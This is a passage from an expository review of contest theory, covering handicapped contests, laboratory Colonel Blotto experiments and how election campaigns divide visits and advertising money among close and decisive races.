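Often the rules must treat both players alike, so that the same number of victories earns either player the same prize. The best rule then gives the whole prize to a player who wins by a large enough margin, and otherwise splits it equally. An underdog with little hope of winning outright can still compete for half the prize. Fan and colleagues point to Chile's former electoral system, in which a list won both of a district's seats only if it had more than twice as many votes as the runner-up.

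They compare the two kinds of rule for seven battles:

| Favourite's chance in each battle | Best rule if it may name a player | Best rule if it may not | Effort under the second rule, as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Four victories win | Four victories win | 100% |
| 65% | Favourite needs five, underdog three | Four victories win | 72% |
| 70% | Favourite needs five, underdog three | Five victories win, 4–3 is a split | 59% |

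When the favourite has a 70% chance of winning each battle, treating the teams equally limits how much effort the organiser can add, because a fifth victory must earn either team the same extra half of the prize, and the underdog is unlikely to get close to five. The favourite wins exactly four of the other six battles 32% of the time, but the underdog does so only 6% of the time. The average is 19%, barely above the 18.5% chance that the other battles split evenly, which drives effort under simple majority rule. Splitting the prize after a close result therefore adds less than 4% to total effort.

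These cases also require very unequal players. The comparison holds when r is at most 1/7. Luck then matters so much that, for the favourite to have a 70% chance of winning each battle, effort must cost the underdog at least 377 times as much. The result for rules that treat players equally extends to r = 1/4, but the same 70% chance still requires a cost ratio of about 30 to 1. Fan and colleagues show that, with an odd number of battles and r low enough for both results to hold, simple majority rule is best under either restriction whenever the cost ratio is below about 7.4.

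### Handicaps within a single contest

So far the organiser could change the reward for winning a battle but not the odds of winning it. Many organisers can also change the odds, for instance by giving some applicants bonus points. The usual argument for helping the weaker side is that an underdog with little chance of winning makes little effort, which lets the favourite relax.

Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 under the lottery rule, and each unit of effort costs A's player 1 and B's player 4. A's player puts in 16 units and B's player puts in 4, so A's player wins 80% of the time. If the organiser counts each unit from B's player as four, the contest becomes even. The players then put in 25 and 6.25 units, which raises their total actual effort from 20 to 31.25.

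In *On the Optimal Design of Biased Contests*, Fu and Wu (2019) prove that equalising the odds always maximises total effort when there are two players and the return on effort doesn't rise with effort. They also show that an organiser who can multiply the players' efforts gains nothing by also adding free units of effort.

With three or more players, fully equalising their chances of winning is no longer the best policy. Suppose the lottery rule applies, each unit of effort costs 1, and the prize is worth 100 to two players and 50 to a third. Without any handicap, the third player stays out and total effort is 50. By Fu and Wu's method, the best rule counts each unit of her effort as 5/3 units, which gives the players chances of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% and raises total effort to 56.3. Counting her effort double would equalise the chances but raise total effort to only 55.6, because it would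 give too much of the chance of winning to the player whose effort responds least to it.

Under other contest rules, Fu and Wu find that the strongest player can be the least likely to win, or that the best rule favours stronger players over weaker ones. An organiser who wants the most effort from the eventual winner should keep only the two strongest players active. In *Information Favoritism and Scoring Bias in Contests*, Deng, Fang and colleagues find that an even contest between two equally informed players always maximises total effort. But for some other goals, it can be better to tell one player privately about the prize's value and favour the other in the scoring.

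Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, dispute the usual argument even for two players, showing that inequality can raise total effort if the contest rule does not make effort more effective in close contests. In a version of their main example, a player's chance of winning a prize of 100 rises by one percentage point for each unit of her own effort and falls by one for each unit of her rival's. The cost of effort is its square divided by 20, so equal players put in 10 units each. If one player's effort instead counts double and the other's counts half, the favourite puts in 20 units and the underdog 5, for a total of 25 instead of 20. The favourite wins 87.5% of the time but does not ease off, because another unit of effort raises her chance by the same amount however large her lead.

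This example changes the contest rule, so it doesn't contradict Fu and Wu's result for two players. Drugov and Ryvkin's other objection applies to the lottery rule as well. Whether inequality discourages effort depends on what stays fixed when the players become less equal. With a prize of 100, total effort under the lottery rule is 100/(c_A + c_B). If the costs change from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 1.5, the average cost stays the same and total effort stays at 50. But if average ability, measured as units of effort per unit of cost, stays the same while the two abilities change from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, the costs become 2/3 and 2, and total effort falls to 37.5.

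Evidence from sport is also mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which a star's presence was associated with worse performances by rivals in golf and chess, but better ones in sprinting and swimming.

### Evening up many battles at once

An organiser can also help a weaker player by letting her effort in one battle carry over to others, as an advertisement on one channel may help sales on another. In *Interconnected Contests*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2025) study two players who fight every battle, pay for their own effort and want as much total value as possible. Each player has a network that determines how much of her effort in one battle also counts in each of the others.

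Suppose three battles are worth 100 each, the lottery rule applies, and effort costs one player twice as much as the other. Without networks, the stronger player wins each battle two-thirds of the time, and total effort is 100. Now suppose that half of every unit of effort the weaker player puts into a battle also counts in each of the other two. Each unit then counts as two units in total, which offsets her higher cost. Every battle becomes balanced, and total effort rises to 112.5.

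Dziubiński and colleagues show that total effort is highest when the network gives the stronger player no links and the weaker player links just strong enough to make up for her costs. Giving both players the same network would change neither the odds nor total effort.

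## Laboratory experiments on dividing a budget

In a typical experiment, two students each divide tokens among several boxes, and the experimenter pays them according to the boxes they win. The experimenter chooses the budgets, the values of the boxes and the rule for winning, so the theory gives an exact prediction to compare with what the students do.

### When one side has more to spend

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) gave one player in each pair 200 tokens and the other 120. The 128 subjects, all undergraduates at Purdue University, divided their tokens among eight boxes of equal value. Each subject played 15 rounds in which the larger amount won the box and 15 under the lottery rule.

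| Rule | Predicted division | Stronger side's predicted share of boxes | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger amount wins | Both randomise between 0 and 50 per box, and the weaker side leaves 40% of boxes empty | 70% | 71% |
| Lottery | 25 tokens in every box against 15 | 62.5% | 64% |

The budgets were the same under both rules, so the rule alone accounts for the stronger side's extra winnings in the first row.

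Winnings are a weak test of whether players randomise correctly, though. Against an opponent who follows the equilibrium, a weaker player who put 15 tokens in every box in every round would still win 30% of the boxes, because the opponent puts in less than 15 three times out of ten. She would win fewer boxes only if the opponent noticed her mistake.

The divisions also had the main features of the equilibrium. When the larger amount won the box, weaker players often left some boxes empty, while stronger players usually put something in each. Only 0.5% of all amounts were above 50. But both sides chose very small and moderately large amounts more often than in the equilibrium, and amounts in between less often.

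Under the lottery rule, the amounts placed in each box centred on 25 tokens for stronger players and 15 for weaker players, but varied widely. In the last five rounds, only 43% of the stronger players' choices and 37% of the weaker players' choices matched the prediction exactly, about the same as in the first five. Players had little to gain from matching it exactly. If a weaker player gave up two boxes and put 20 tokens in each of the other six, she would win 33% of the boxes on average, compared with 37.5% if she put 15 in each of the eight.

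As Duffy and Matros describe it, the experimenter in Avrahami and Kareev's *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?* opened only one box from each player and compared the contents. This rule makes it especially important for the weaker player to concentrate her units in fewer boxes. Suppose the players have 16 and 24 units for eight boxes. If both divide evenly, every comparison is 2 against 3, and the weaker player always loses. If she instead puts 4 units in each of four boxes and leaves the rest empty, she wins half the time against an even division. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the weaker players in this experiment did leave boxes empty, and winnings agreed with the theory.

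Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues (2014), in *Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions*, asked which battles weaker players give up when some are more likely to count than others. The experiment had eight battles, and each battle's chance of counting served as its value. According to *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* (Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, 2015), average wins in the 2014 experiment reflected the players' relative strength, and more valuable battles tended to receive more of the budget.

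That correlation fits the equilibrium, but it would also appear if weaker players always abandoned the least valuable battles. In the Lotto solution described earlier, the weaker side leaves high-value and low-value battles empty equally often. A test of this prediction has to compare how often weaker players abandon each battle, as well as how much they spend on it.

### One large battle and several small ones

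Montero and colleagues studied contests in which the player who commits more to a battle wins it, and a player needs battles worth a majority of the total value to win the contest. In their experiment, 148 undergraduates at the University of Nottingham each played all 45 rounds against the same opponent, with 120 tokens per round and £0.50 for each round won. In two of the three versions, one battle was worth more than the others, and a player could win by taking either that battle and any other or all the others.

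| Values of the battles | Large battle's share of total value | Predicted share of tokens | Actual share, all rounds | Actual share, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% | 35% | 34% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 43% | 58% | 49% | 47% |

The three battles in the first row were identical, and "large" refers to the one at the top of the screen. That battle received about 5% more than its proportional share. The large battle was also at the top of the screen in the other versions. In the version with four battles, it received 5% more than its proportional share, so its position alone could explain the excess.

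With five battles, the large one received 14% more than its proportional share, an excess that is harder to attribute to position. The subjects apparently recognised that it was more important than its value suggested, but they still spent much less on it than the theory predicts. Their opponents also spent too little on it, yet players who put more into it did not win more often.

The theory also predicts that players will rarely limit themselves to the minimum set of battles they need. With three equal battles, players were predicted to put tokens in only two about 7% of the time, but they did so 42% of the time. They targeted a minimum set about 32% of the time with four battles and 31% with five, compared with predictions of 6% and 8%.

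Montero and colleagues give an example of how to exploit this habit. Suppose an opponent always puts 60 tokens in each of two battles, chosen at random, and nothing in the third. A player who chooses 61, 58 and 1 wins two-thirds of the time. Her 61 tokens always win their battle, so she needs only one more. She gets it whenever the opponent leaves either of the other two empty, because even one token wins an empty battle. B's manager used a very small reward in the same way in the opening example. Players in the experiment gradually learned to spread their tokens more widely. By the end, in the versions with four and five battles, they covered all the battles about as often as predicted.

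### The same battle, with and without a chance to decide the contest

Duffy and Matros provide the clearest laboratory evidence on pivotality. In their experiment, 144 University of Pittsburgh undergraduates each divided 120 tokens among four battles under the lottery rule. They played 20 rounds to win as much value as possible and 20 to win a majority. Half faced the battles described earlier, worth 35, 30, 25 and 10, and the other half faced battles worth 45, 25, 20 and 10.

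| Values of the battles | Goal | Predicted tokens | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Most value | 42, 36, 30, 12 | 44.6, 39.7, 27.7, 8.0 |
| 35, 30, 25, 10 | Majority | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 34.7, 45.1, 35.9, 4.3 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Most value | 54, 30, 24, 12 | 60.1, 31.8, 19.1, 9.0 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | Majority | 60, 20, 20, 20 | 58.9, 22.7, 19.4, 18.9 |

The smallest battle is worth 10 in every row. When players want a majority, this battle can never change the winner under the first set of values, but under the second it is as pivotal as the battles worth 25 and 20. Players gave it 4.3 tokens on average under the first set and 18.9 under the second, although its value, their budgets and the lottery rule were the same.

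The averages also differ consistently from the predictions. When players wanted as much value as possible, they put too much into the most valuable battle and too little into the least valuable. When they wanted a majority, the battle worth 30 received more than those worth 35 and 25, although all three were equally pivotal. Duffy and Matros suggest that players may have expected their opponents to choose the highest or lowest of the three.

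Duffy and Matros also report that the equilibrium division was the best reply to the average division in all four cases. This is not very surprising, because under the lottery rule the equilibrium would be close to the best reply even if an opponent with the same budget had made moderate mistakes in any direction. By the earlier formula, the return on one more token in a battle is proportional to y/(x + y)², where x is the player's own amount and y is the opponent's. When x equals y, a small change in y leaves this return almost unchanged, so the best reply hardly changes either.

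Such mistakes also have little effect on a player's expected result. A player who used the average division in the first row against an equilibrium opponent would expect 49.8 points instead of 50. At 20 cents per point, the loss is about 5 cents in a round that had a one in twenty chance of counting for payment. In the second row, the average division would win a majority 48.4% of the time instead of 50%.

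A battle's importance can also depend on which other battles a player wins. *An experimental investigation of simultaneous multi-battle contests with strategic complementarities* (Deck, Sarangi and Wiser, 2017) used the board game Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A Tullock contest decided who controlled each region, and a player needed the right combination of regions to win. In a game with few regions, average behaviour largely agreed with the theory.

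### Averages and individual choices

Average spending can be close to the prediction even when few players choose the predicted division. In Duffy and Matros's majority contest with battles worth 35, 30 and 25, where the predicted amount was 40 in each, players chose exactly 40 only 11% to 22% of the time. They put something into the useless fourth battle 57% of the time across all rounds and 54% of the time in the last five rounds.

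Players who deviated more from the prediction under one goal tended to deviate more under the other, with a correlation of about 0.5. Deviations were larger when the goal was to win a majority, probably because working out how often a battle is pivotal is harder than dividing tokens in proportion to value.

When the larger amount wins a battle, a single choice is much weaker evidence of whether a player is following an equilibrium. In an experiment by Arad and Rubinstein, players divided 120 units among six equal battles, and both sides lost a battle if they tied. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* proves that any division with at most 40 units in each battle is part of some equilibrium strategy. This includes (20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20), although two players who both chose it would win nothing. A researcher therefore has to look at how often players choose each division.

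Unequal battles can make the prediction much narrower. Montero and colleagues' contest with five battles has 430,256 possible ways to divide the budget, ignoring the order of the small battles, and the equilibrium they computed uses only 821 of them. They did not expect anyone to find such a strategy, so they tested its general features.

The order of the battles on the screen also affected choices, but not always in the same direction. Chowdhury and colleagues found that players put more into the first four boxes than the last four. The cursor started in the first box, which may have caused this. Duffy and Matros listed the battles from most to least valuable in half of their sessions and in reverse order in the rest. Their players tended to save tokens for the battles at the end of the list. This effect was always less than 5 tokens out of 120, but in Montero and colleagues' version with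 four battles, the large battle received only about 2 tokens more than its proportional share.

Repeating amounts was a more serious habit, because a predictable division is easy to beat when the larger amount wins. Chowdhury and colleagues paired half of their subjects with changing opponents and the rest with the same opponent throughout. Stronger players left the amount in a box unchanged from one round to the next 52% of the time with changing opponents and about 18% of the time with a fixed opponent. For weaker players, the figures were 36% and 24%. Players with changing opponents were also more likely to repeat an amount in a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect. The effect disappeared with a fixed opponent, who could learn to expect it.

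Some players were better than others. In Montero and colleagues' experiment, each pair played 45 rounds, and the two players' numbers of wins differed by 6.8 on average. If both had followed the equilibrium, luck would have produced an average difference of 5.4. In one pair, a player won 34 rounds to 11. Players who changed their divisions more from round to round won more often.

### Players who choose for themselves

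In all these experiments, one person divided the whole budget. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) instead studied a committee, split into a majority and a minority, in which each member has her own budget of votes to spend over several issues. If everyone spread their votes evenly, the majority would win every issue, so minority members have to concentrate their votes, and majority members have to guess where. Subjects did not follow the equilibrium strategies, but the minority won as often as the theory predicts. The experiment is a Blotto game between teams without managers, and it shows that a weaker team can concentrate its votes effectively even when its members divide their budgets separately.

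In the reward model, players decide how hard to work, and laboratory players often work harder than the theory predicts. Chowdhury and colleagues note that such overspending is usual in experiments where players can keep what they do not spend. It cannot occur in contests with fixed budgets. Montero and colleagues cite a three-battle experiment by Mago and Sheremeta, with a majority rule and no obligation to spend, in which total bids were too high.

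Overspending also complicates the discouragement effect described in the previous section. In theory, a best-of-three contest between equal players ends after two battles when the greater effort always wins, but 38% of such contests in the laboratory went to a third. In experiments on sequential contests, winning the first battle did give players an advantage, but players spent more in total than when the battles were simultaneous, although the theory predicts less spending. Each player fought every battle herself, so these experiments do not test Fu and colleagues' prediction that early results leave the odds unchanged when teammates fight the later battles.

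Experiments on unequal players are more relevant to closeness. The salience formula gives one-sided battles less of the budget, partly because both players make less effort there. *Enlarging the market yet decreasing the profit* (2016) supports this in its review of earlier experiments, reporting that inequality lowered investment overall, especially by weaker players. In the Tullock model, two players with the same reward spend the same amount on effort, however unequal their abilities. If the weaker player cuts her spending more than the stronger player does, the battle is even more one-sided than a manager would calculate from the players' costs.

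But weaker players do not always hold back. In *Inequality and competitive effort* (2021), less able players competed very aggressively compared with their stronger opponents. In a second study, which varied the size of the disadvantage, the weaker players tended either to give up or to match their opponents' effort. The paper attributes this behaviour to a desire to win.

A desire to win one's own battle works like the separate battle prizes discussed earlier. This is a problem for the theory of promised rewards, because managers could no longer work out the odds from those rewards alone.

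### Testing reward schedule alignment

None of these experiments tests reward schedule alignment directly, because none has managers who divide a budget of promised rewards between players. Most also could not distinguish alignment from simpler explanations. In Chowdhury and colleagues' lottery contest, the budgets differ but the battles are identical, so both sides should divide evenly under many rules. In Duffy and Matros's contests, the battles differ but the two players have equal budgets and no advantages, so their divisions should be similar on average for almost any reason, including a shared mistake.

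These designs also don't make some battles closer than others. In equilibrium, every battle in Duffy and Matros's experiment is balanced, and the stronger side in Chowdhury and colleagues' lottery contest has the same 62.5% chance of winning each box. The experiments therefore show that people respond to a battle's value and to how likely it is to decide the contest, but not whether they spend less on a battle because it is one-sided.

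A stronger test would need unequal budgets and battles that favour different sides. Suppose the lottery rule applies, and A has 100 tokens and B has 50. The experimenter sets a bias in each of three battles so that A's equilibrium chances are 50%, 99% and 1%. By the salience formula, A should put about 96 tokens in the first battle and 2 in each of the others, and B should put in 48, 1 and 1. If players instead prioritised the battles they were likely to win, A would put more into the second battle and B more into the third.

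The experimenter could then change the bias in the third battle so that A's chance there was also 99%. The first battle would still be balanced, but its predicted share would fall from 96% to a third. This difference would be easy to detect despite the habits and errors found in earlier experiments. The division would also matter to the players, because the earlier calculation for these chances showed that dividing evenly in the first version would be a serious mistake.

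Tokens would be enough for this part of the test, since direct spending with a suitable bias gives managers the same problem as promised rewards. Testing whether the odds in a battle follow the ratio of the two promises would still require real players, real effort and rewards that depend on the team's victory. If the odds do not follow that ratio, managers who divide tokens exactly as predicted could still be wrong to divide promises the same way.

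## Election campaigns: do close and decisive races receive more?

Unlike the laboratory experiments, election campaigns combine unequal budgets with battles that favour one side. They are also unusually well documented, because candidates travel in public, tracking companies log their advertisements, and polls show in advance which races look one-sided.

A campaign differs from the team model in two ways. First, it spends its money before the result instead of promising rewards for a victory, though this need not change the share of the budget each battle receives. Second, and more seriously, a legislator's own seat is a separate prize, so she and her donors may fight hard for it even when it cannot affect the majority. Presidential elections avoid this problem because a candidate who loses the Electoral College gains nothing from the states she won.

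### Visits to states that could decide the presidency

Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, calculated how presidential candidates should divide their resources among the states to maximize their chance of winning. The correlation between this division and their actual visits was 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004.

Strömberg (2001), in *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation*, an early draft of this work, gives two candidates the same number of campaign days. Each extra day in a state wins less additional support there. Voters also respond to their party leanings and to two surprises, one national and one confined to their state. The candidates know how large these surprises tend to be, but not which way they will go.

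Because of the national surprise, the states' results are not independent. The model treats them as independent for any given national swing, then averages over all possible swings. In equilibrium, both candidates divide their days in the same way, and an extra day brings each candidate the same return in every state. That return depends on Q, which measures how much a small rise in support in the state would improve the candidate's chance of winning the presidency.

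Q is almost exactly proportional to the probability that a state is both decisive and very close in the same election. To check this, Strömberg simulated a million outcomes for each election from 1988 to 2000 and counted how often each state decided the presidency with the winner's share below 51%. The correlation between these counts and Q, after dividing by electoral votes, was 0.994. If support rises with the logarithm of the number of days, a state's share of the visits is its Q divided by the sum of Q over all states. Q therefore has the same role as salience in the managers' formula, but it also allows for national swings.

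States with more electoral votes have a higher Q, roughly in proportion. Q also depends on a state's political leaning, but the state with the most even polls is not always the best target. Suppose the Republicans lead 60–40 nationally. The presidency is in doubt only if a large national swing brings the country level, and that swing would also bring level a state that leans 60–40 Republican. But states can also swing independently, which makes a state more likely to be close if it starts near 50–50. With the draft's estimates, these two effects carry about equal weight, so the best target is a state where the Republicans lead 55–45.

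A smaller effect favours large states where the candidate leading overall is also ahead. The leader wants to secure them, and the opponent needs an upset there. Snyder's model of legislative seats gave a similar result. In 2000 this effect slightly raised the predicted visits to Michigan, where Al Gore led, and lowered those to North Carolina, where George W. Bush led.

To estimate the size of the surprises, Strömberg compared September forecasts with state results in the 14 elections from 1948 to 2000. The forecasts used polls, past votes and economic growth, among other things. For elections after 1984, the typical state surprise was about 3 percentage points of the vote in an evenly divided state, and the typical national surprise was a little over 1 point. The table compares the resulting predictions with the candidates' visits:

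| Election | Correlation between predicted and actual visits | The same, per electoral vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1996 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 1992 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1988 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

The second column is the stricter test, because almost any sensible plan sends candidates to large states more often. The theory did well on that test in 2000 and badly in 1996 and 1988, when one candidate had a clear lead in September. Strömberg suggests that candidates in uneven races may have aims besides winning, and that they find it harder to work out which states matter.

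The predictions also depend on how quickly the effect of another visit declines. If the effect of visits is logarithmic, doubling Q doubles a state's visits. Strömberg's estimate implies a slower decline, under which doubling Q would multiply visits by about seven. But that estimate is very imprecise, so the data are a better guide to which states should receive the most visits than to how many more they should receive.

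### Fewer states worth visiting

Candidates now concentrate on far fewer states than they once did. According to *The Electoral College* (Strömberg, 2024), California received 12% of candidate visits in 1976 and New York 10%, more than any other states. In 2020 neither received any, and Florida and Pennsylvania received the most. Inequality in visits per voter, measured by the Gini coefficient, more than doubled between the two elections.

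Campaign events were spread almost as unequally across states in 2016, before the pandemic reduced travel, as in 2020. *Every Vote Equal*, a book that argues for a national popular vote, counts 399 campaign events in the 2016 general election, 375 of them in 12 closely divided states.

Strömberg attributes the change to polarisation and better polls. Republican states have become more Republican and Democratic states more Democratic, so fewer are close. Better polls let candidates identify the safe states earlier and with more confidence. For example, suppose forecasts of a party's vote share in a state have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A state with a forecast of 55–45 is then 61% as likely to end in a near tie as a state with a forecast of 50–50, and a state at 60–40 is 14% as likely. Even if no voter changes her mind, better polls that cut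 the standard deviation to 3 points would lower these figures to 25% and 0.4%.

Campaigns divide their resources unequally among states mainly because the winner of a state gets all its electoral votes. Candidates can hope to move only a few percent of voters, so they can ignore a state where one party has a large lead. Strömberg finds that the inequality would be virtually the same if small states had no extra electoral votes and each state's electoral votes were proportional to its number of voters.

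### Where the money went in 2024

Advertising is concentrated in the same way. The table gives presidential ad spending in the seven battleground states from 22 July 2024, just after Joe Biden left the race, to election day. The figures come from *Cycle in Review* (2024) by AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising.

| State | Electoral votes | Spending ($ million) | Per electoral vote ($ million) |
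|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 513 | 27 |
| Michigan | 15 | 358 | 24 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 229 | 23 |
| Nevada | 6 | 110 | 18 |
| Georgia | 16 | 283 | 18 |
| Arizona | 11 | 192 | 17 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 210 | 13 |

These states have 17% of the electoral votes but received 79% of the $2.4 billion that both parties spent in this period. Size alone cannot explain the differences among them. Georgia and North Carolina each have sixteen electoral votes, yet Georgia received a third more money. Wisconsin has only ten votes but received more than North Carolina. Under the 3/2 rule, North Carolina would have received twice as much as Wisconsin.

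Florida is an even clearer case. Michigan Public (2024) reported that general-election advertising there fell from $371 million in 2020 to $4 million in 2024. By then Florida had gained one electoral vote but was no longer competitive.

Every seat in the House of Representatives counts the same towards the majority, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of closeness on spending. AdImpact grouped the 2024 House races by the ratings of the *Cook Political Report*, a newsletter that forecasts elections. Spending averaged $35 million in toss-ups and $20 million in races that leaned towards one party. The 22 toss-ups, 5% of all districts, received about 44% of House spending. The most expensive race, in New York's 19th district, cost $50 million.

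If discriminatory power and pivotality were the same in both groups, the salience formula would produce the ratio of 20 to 35 when the favourites in the leaning races had an 83% chance of winning. That figure is believable, but the comparison is rough, because donors decide much of the spending and advertising prices vary by district. It also provides little evidence of whether parties aim for a majority or for as many seats as possible, because when the fight for the majority is close, seats differ little in pivotality and both goals lead to similar spending.

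### Do the two sides use the same proportions?

*Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* (Acharya, Grillo and colleagues, 2023) studies two candidates who divide fixed budgets over the weeks of one campaign. A candidate's lead in the polls changes with both sides' spending and with random events, and part of any lead fades each week. Whoever leads on election day wins. The budget problem is similar to dividing a budget across battles, except that no one wins an individual week.

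If the effect of spending is homogeneous, then each week both candidates spend the same fraction of their remaining budgets. The ratio of their spending therefore equals the ratio of their initial budgets, whoever is ahead. This result is the counterpart of reward schedule alignment and follows from much the same reasoning. Because leads fade, both candidates spend more as election day approaches. For example, when only the ratio of spending matters and leads lose a fifth of their size each week, spending rises by 25% a week. Acharya and colleagues extend the result to campaigns in several media markets, where both candidates spend the same fraction of their remaining budgets in each market.

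They compared the prediction about weeks with television advertising in 601 races for the House, the Senate and state governorships between 2000 and 2014. In 80% of cases, the fractions of their remaining budgets that the two candidates spent in a given week were within 10 percentage points of each other. This figure overstates the support for the prediction, because such closeness was almost guaranteed in the early weeks. Eleven weeks before the election, candidates spent about 2% of their remaining budgets on average, so a candidate who spent nothing would usually count as matching her opponent. The fractions were within 10 points in 96% of races that week. In the second-to-last full week, when candidates spent 38% on average, the fractions were that close in only 62% of races.

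Acharya and colleagues point out that the differences, measured as percentages of the amounts spent, tend to shrink later in the campaign. But they excluded races in which either candidate bought no advertising for more than half the period, where one side may have given up. Both candidates may also spend more in October simply because voters pay more attention then. The data therefore fit equal proportions over time, but they do not show that the ratio rule is the cause or test whether rivals divide money among districts in the same way.

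Agreement was weaker in lopsided races. In the second-to-last full week, the fractions were within 10 points in 71% of races with a final margin below 5 points and in 59% of the others. A possible explanation from Acharya and colleagues is that if candidates can save money for a later campaign, both spend less when one has a large lead. Their spending then follows the relative value that each places on the money she could save, rather than the ratio of their budgets.

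The 2024 presidential race is useful for comparing states because the two sides had unequal budgets. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Democrats had spent $1.6 billion on advertising since early March and Republicans $956 million, a ratio of 1.67. If both parties had divided their budgets among the states in the same proportions, that ratio would hold in every state. In Pennsylvania, where the two sides spent a combined $610 million, Democrats would then have outspent Republicans by about $154 million. The gap was only $42 million, according to AdImpact, so Republicans put a larger share of their total into the most important state than Democrats did.

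Part of this gap may come from how the budgets are measured. The national totals include online advertising, which campaigns often use to seek donations from supporters in any state. The Wesleyan Media Project (2025), which tracks political advertising, found that Kamala Harris devoted over 40% of her media budget to digital advertising in the general election, compared with 22% for Donald Trump. The numbers of television ads for the two candidates were almost equal. Connecticut Public also reported that each party had put more than a quarter of its advertising money into Pennsylvania. That cannot be true of the totals above, since Pennsylvania's share of the combined spending was then 23%. The calculation must leave some spending out. A fair test would compare only the money each side used to persuade voters in each state.

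Counting candidate visits avoids the problem of measuring budgets, and by this measure the parties look more alike. In Strömberg's draft, the correlation between actual and predicted visits in 2000 was 0.90 for the Republicans and 0.88 for the Democrats. Because the prediction was the same for both parties, their visits must have a correlation of at least 0.58 with each other. But both candidates had about the same number of days to campaign, so this comparison does not show what happens when one side has more.

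In Senate races, no single manager divides a party's money, because each candidate raises much of her own. AdImpact found that Democrats outspent Republicans by $223 million across all Senate races in 2024, yet Republicans spent $51 million more in Ohio and $4 million more in each of Pennsylvania and Michigan. Ohio's figures include almost $60 million of spending on primaries, so spending on the general election there was probably more even. In Pennsylvania, where primaries cost little, Democrats would have outspent Republicans by more than $20 million if both parties had divided their money among the races in the same proportions.

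### What spending reveals about the effect of money

If close races receive more money, the effect of that money is hard to measure. Incumbents in trouble raise and spend more than safe ones, so those who spend the most often win by the least. A simple comparison could make it look as if their spending lost them votes.

Erikson and Palfrey (2000) used game theory in *Equilibria in Campaign Spending Games* to find where this bias is worst. In their model, both candidates spend more when they expect a closer race, but near an even race, small differences in popularity hardly change either closeness or spending. The bias should therefore be small in close races and grow as seats become safer. They found this pattern in two decades of House races with incumbents.

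If both candidates have the same number of days, share the same information and follow Strömberg's theory, they visit every state equally often and their efforts cancel out. Strömberg notes in his draft that no one could then estimate the effect of a visit from the results. He therefore relies on the remaining differences in how often the candidates visit each state, and estimates that one day in a state the opponent never visits is worth about 0.4 percentage points. Those differences may reflect what each campaign knew about the state.

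Gordon and Hartmann (2016), in *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections*, instead use the candidates' advertising in 2000 and 2004 to estimate how they saw the race. They assume that each candidate buys advertising in a market until the cost of one more unit equals the value she places on the resulting rise in her chance of winning. If she spends money in a state that she goes on to win or lose by a wide margin, they infer that she was uncertain about the result. Because they assume that candidates respond to closeness and decisiveness, their estimates cannot test whether candidates do so. Strömberg's comparison can, because he estimated his model from votes and polls before comparing it with the visits.

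Gordon and Hartmann's model is more useful for the question of what would happen under other rules, since it lets total spending change. They calculated how much candidates would have advertised if the national popular vote had decided the presidency:

| Election | National margin | Change in total spending | Change in the variation of advertising across markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About 0.5 points | +13% | −66% |
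| 2004 | 2.5 points | −54% | −89% |

Every state would have received some advertising in both years. In 2000 the national vote was so close that candidates would have doubled their spending outside the battleground states, more than offsetting their cuts within them. In 2004 they would have cut spending in the battleground states without raising it elsewhere. A one-sided contest therefore attracts less total spending when candidates can choose how much money to raise.

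Candidates may also spend for reasons other than winning votes. Bartels (1985), in *Resource Allocation In a Presidential Campaign*, examined records from Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign that listed four kinds of resources by state. Bartels estimated an exponent for each kind, as Colantoni and colleagues had done for visits. An exponent above 1 means that large states get more than their proportional share.

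| Resource | Exponent | Exponent after adjusting for competitiveness and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Television and radio advertising | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Campaign trips | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Money for state organisations | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Campaign staff in the states | 1.13 | 0.99 |

Carter's headquarters directly controlled the advertising and the trips, and campaigners trusted both to win votes. Money and staff for the state organisations also helped keep local supporters happy, and every state got some. In Alaska, the campaign spent $6,000 on advertising and $20,000 on the state organisation. In California, it spent $1.12 million on advertising and $460,000 on the organisation. Researchers who looked only at spending on the state organisations would have concluded that Carter's campaign gave little thought to how the Electoral College works.

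Advertising can serve such purposes too. Bartels quotes the creative director of Gerald Ford's advertising campaign, who admitted that Ford's strategists had given up on Black voters but bought a few spots on Black radio to keep the press from reporting that they had.

In congressional elections, a party may support its sitting members out of loyalty or to influence how they vote. Cox and Shapiro (2024), in *Party Discipline in Elections and Latent Policy Ideals*, model party spending in House elections from 2002 to 2018 as depending on a candidate's chance of winning and the distance between her policies and those the leadership prefers. They find that parties do not reward members in safe seats with campaign spending, partly because those members do not need it. This agrees with the theory that close races receive more, but in their model a party also spends less on a candidate who strays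 from its policies, even if her race is just as close.

Defending incumbents can also be part of a plan to win the majority, as in Snyder's model. Heavy spending on incumbents by the leading party therefore does not by itself show whether the party is protecting its members or its majority. Cox and Shapiro report that Incerti (2018) found that the parties' spending fits a model of seeking as many seats as possible better than one of seeking a majority. If that is right, the parties' House spending depends more on how close a race is than on how likely it is to decide the majority.
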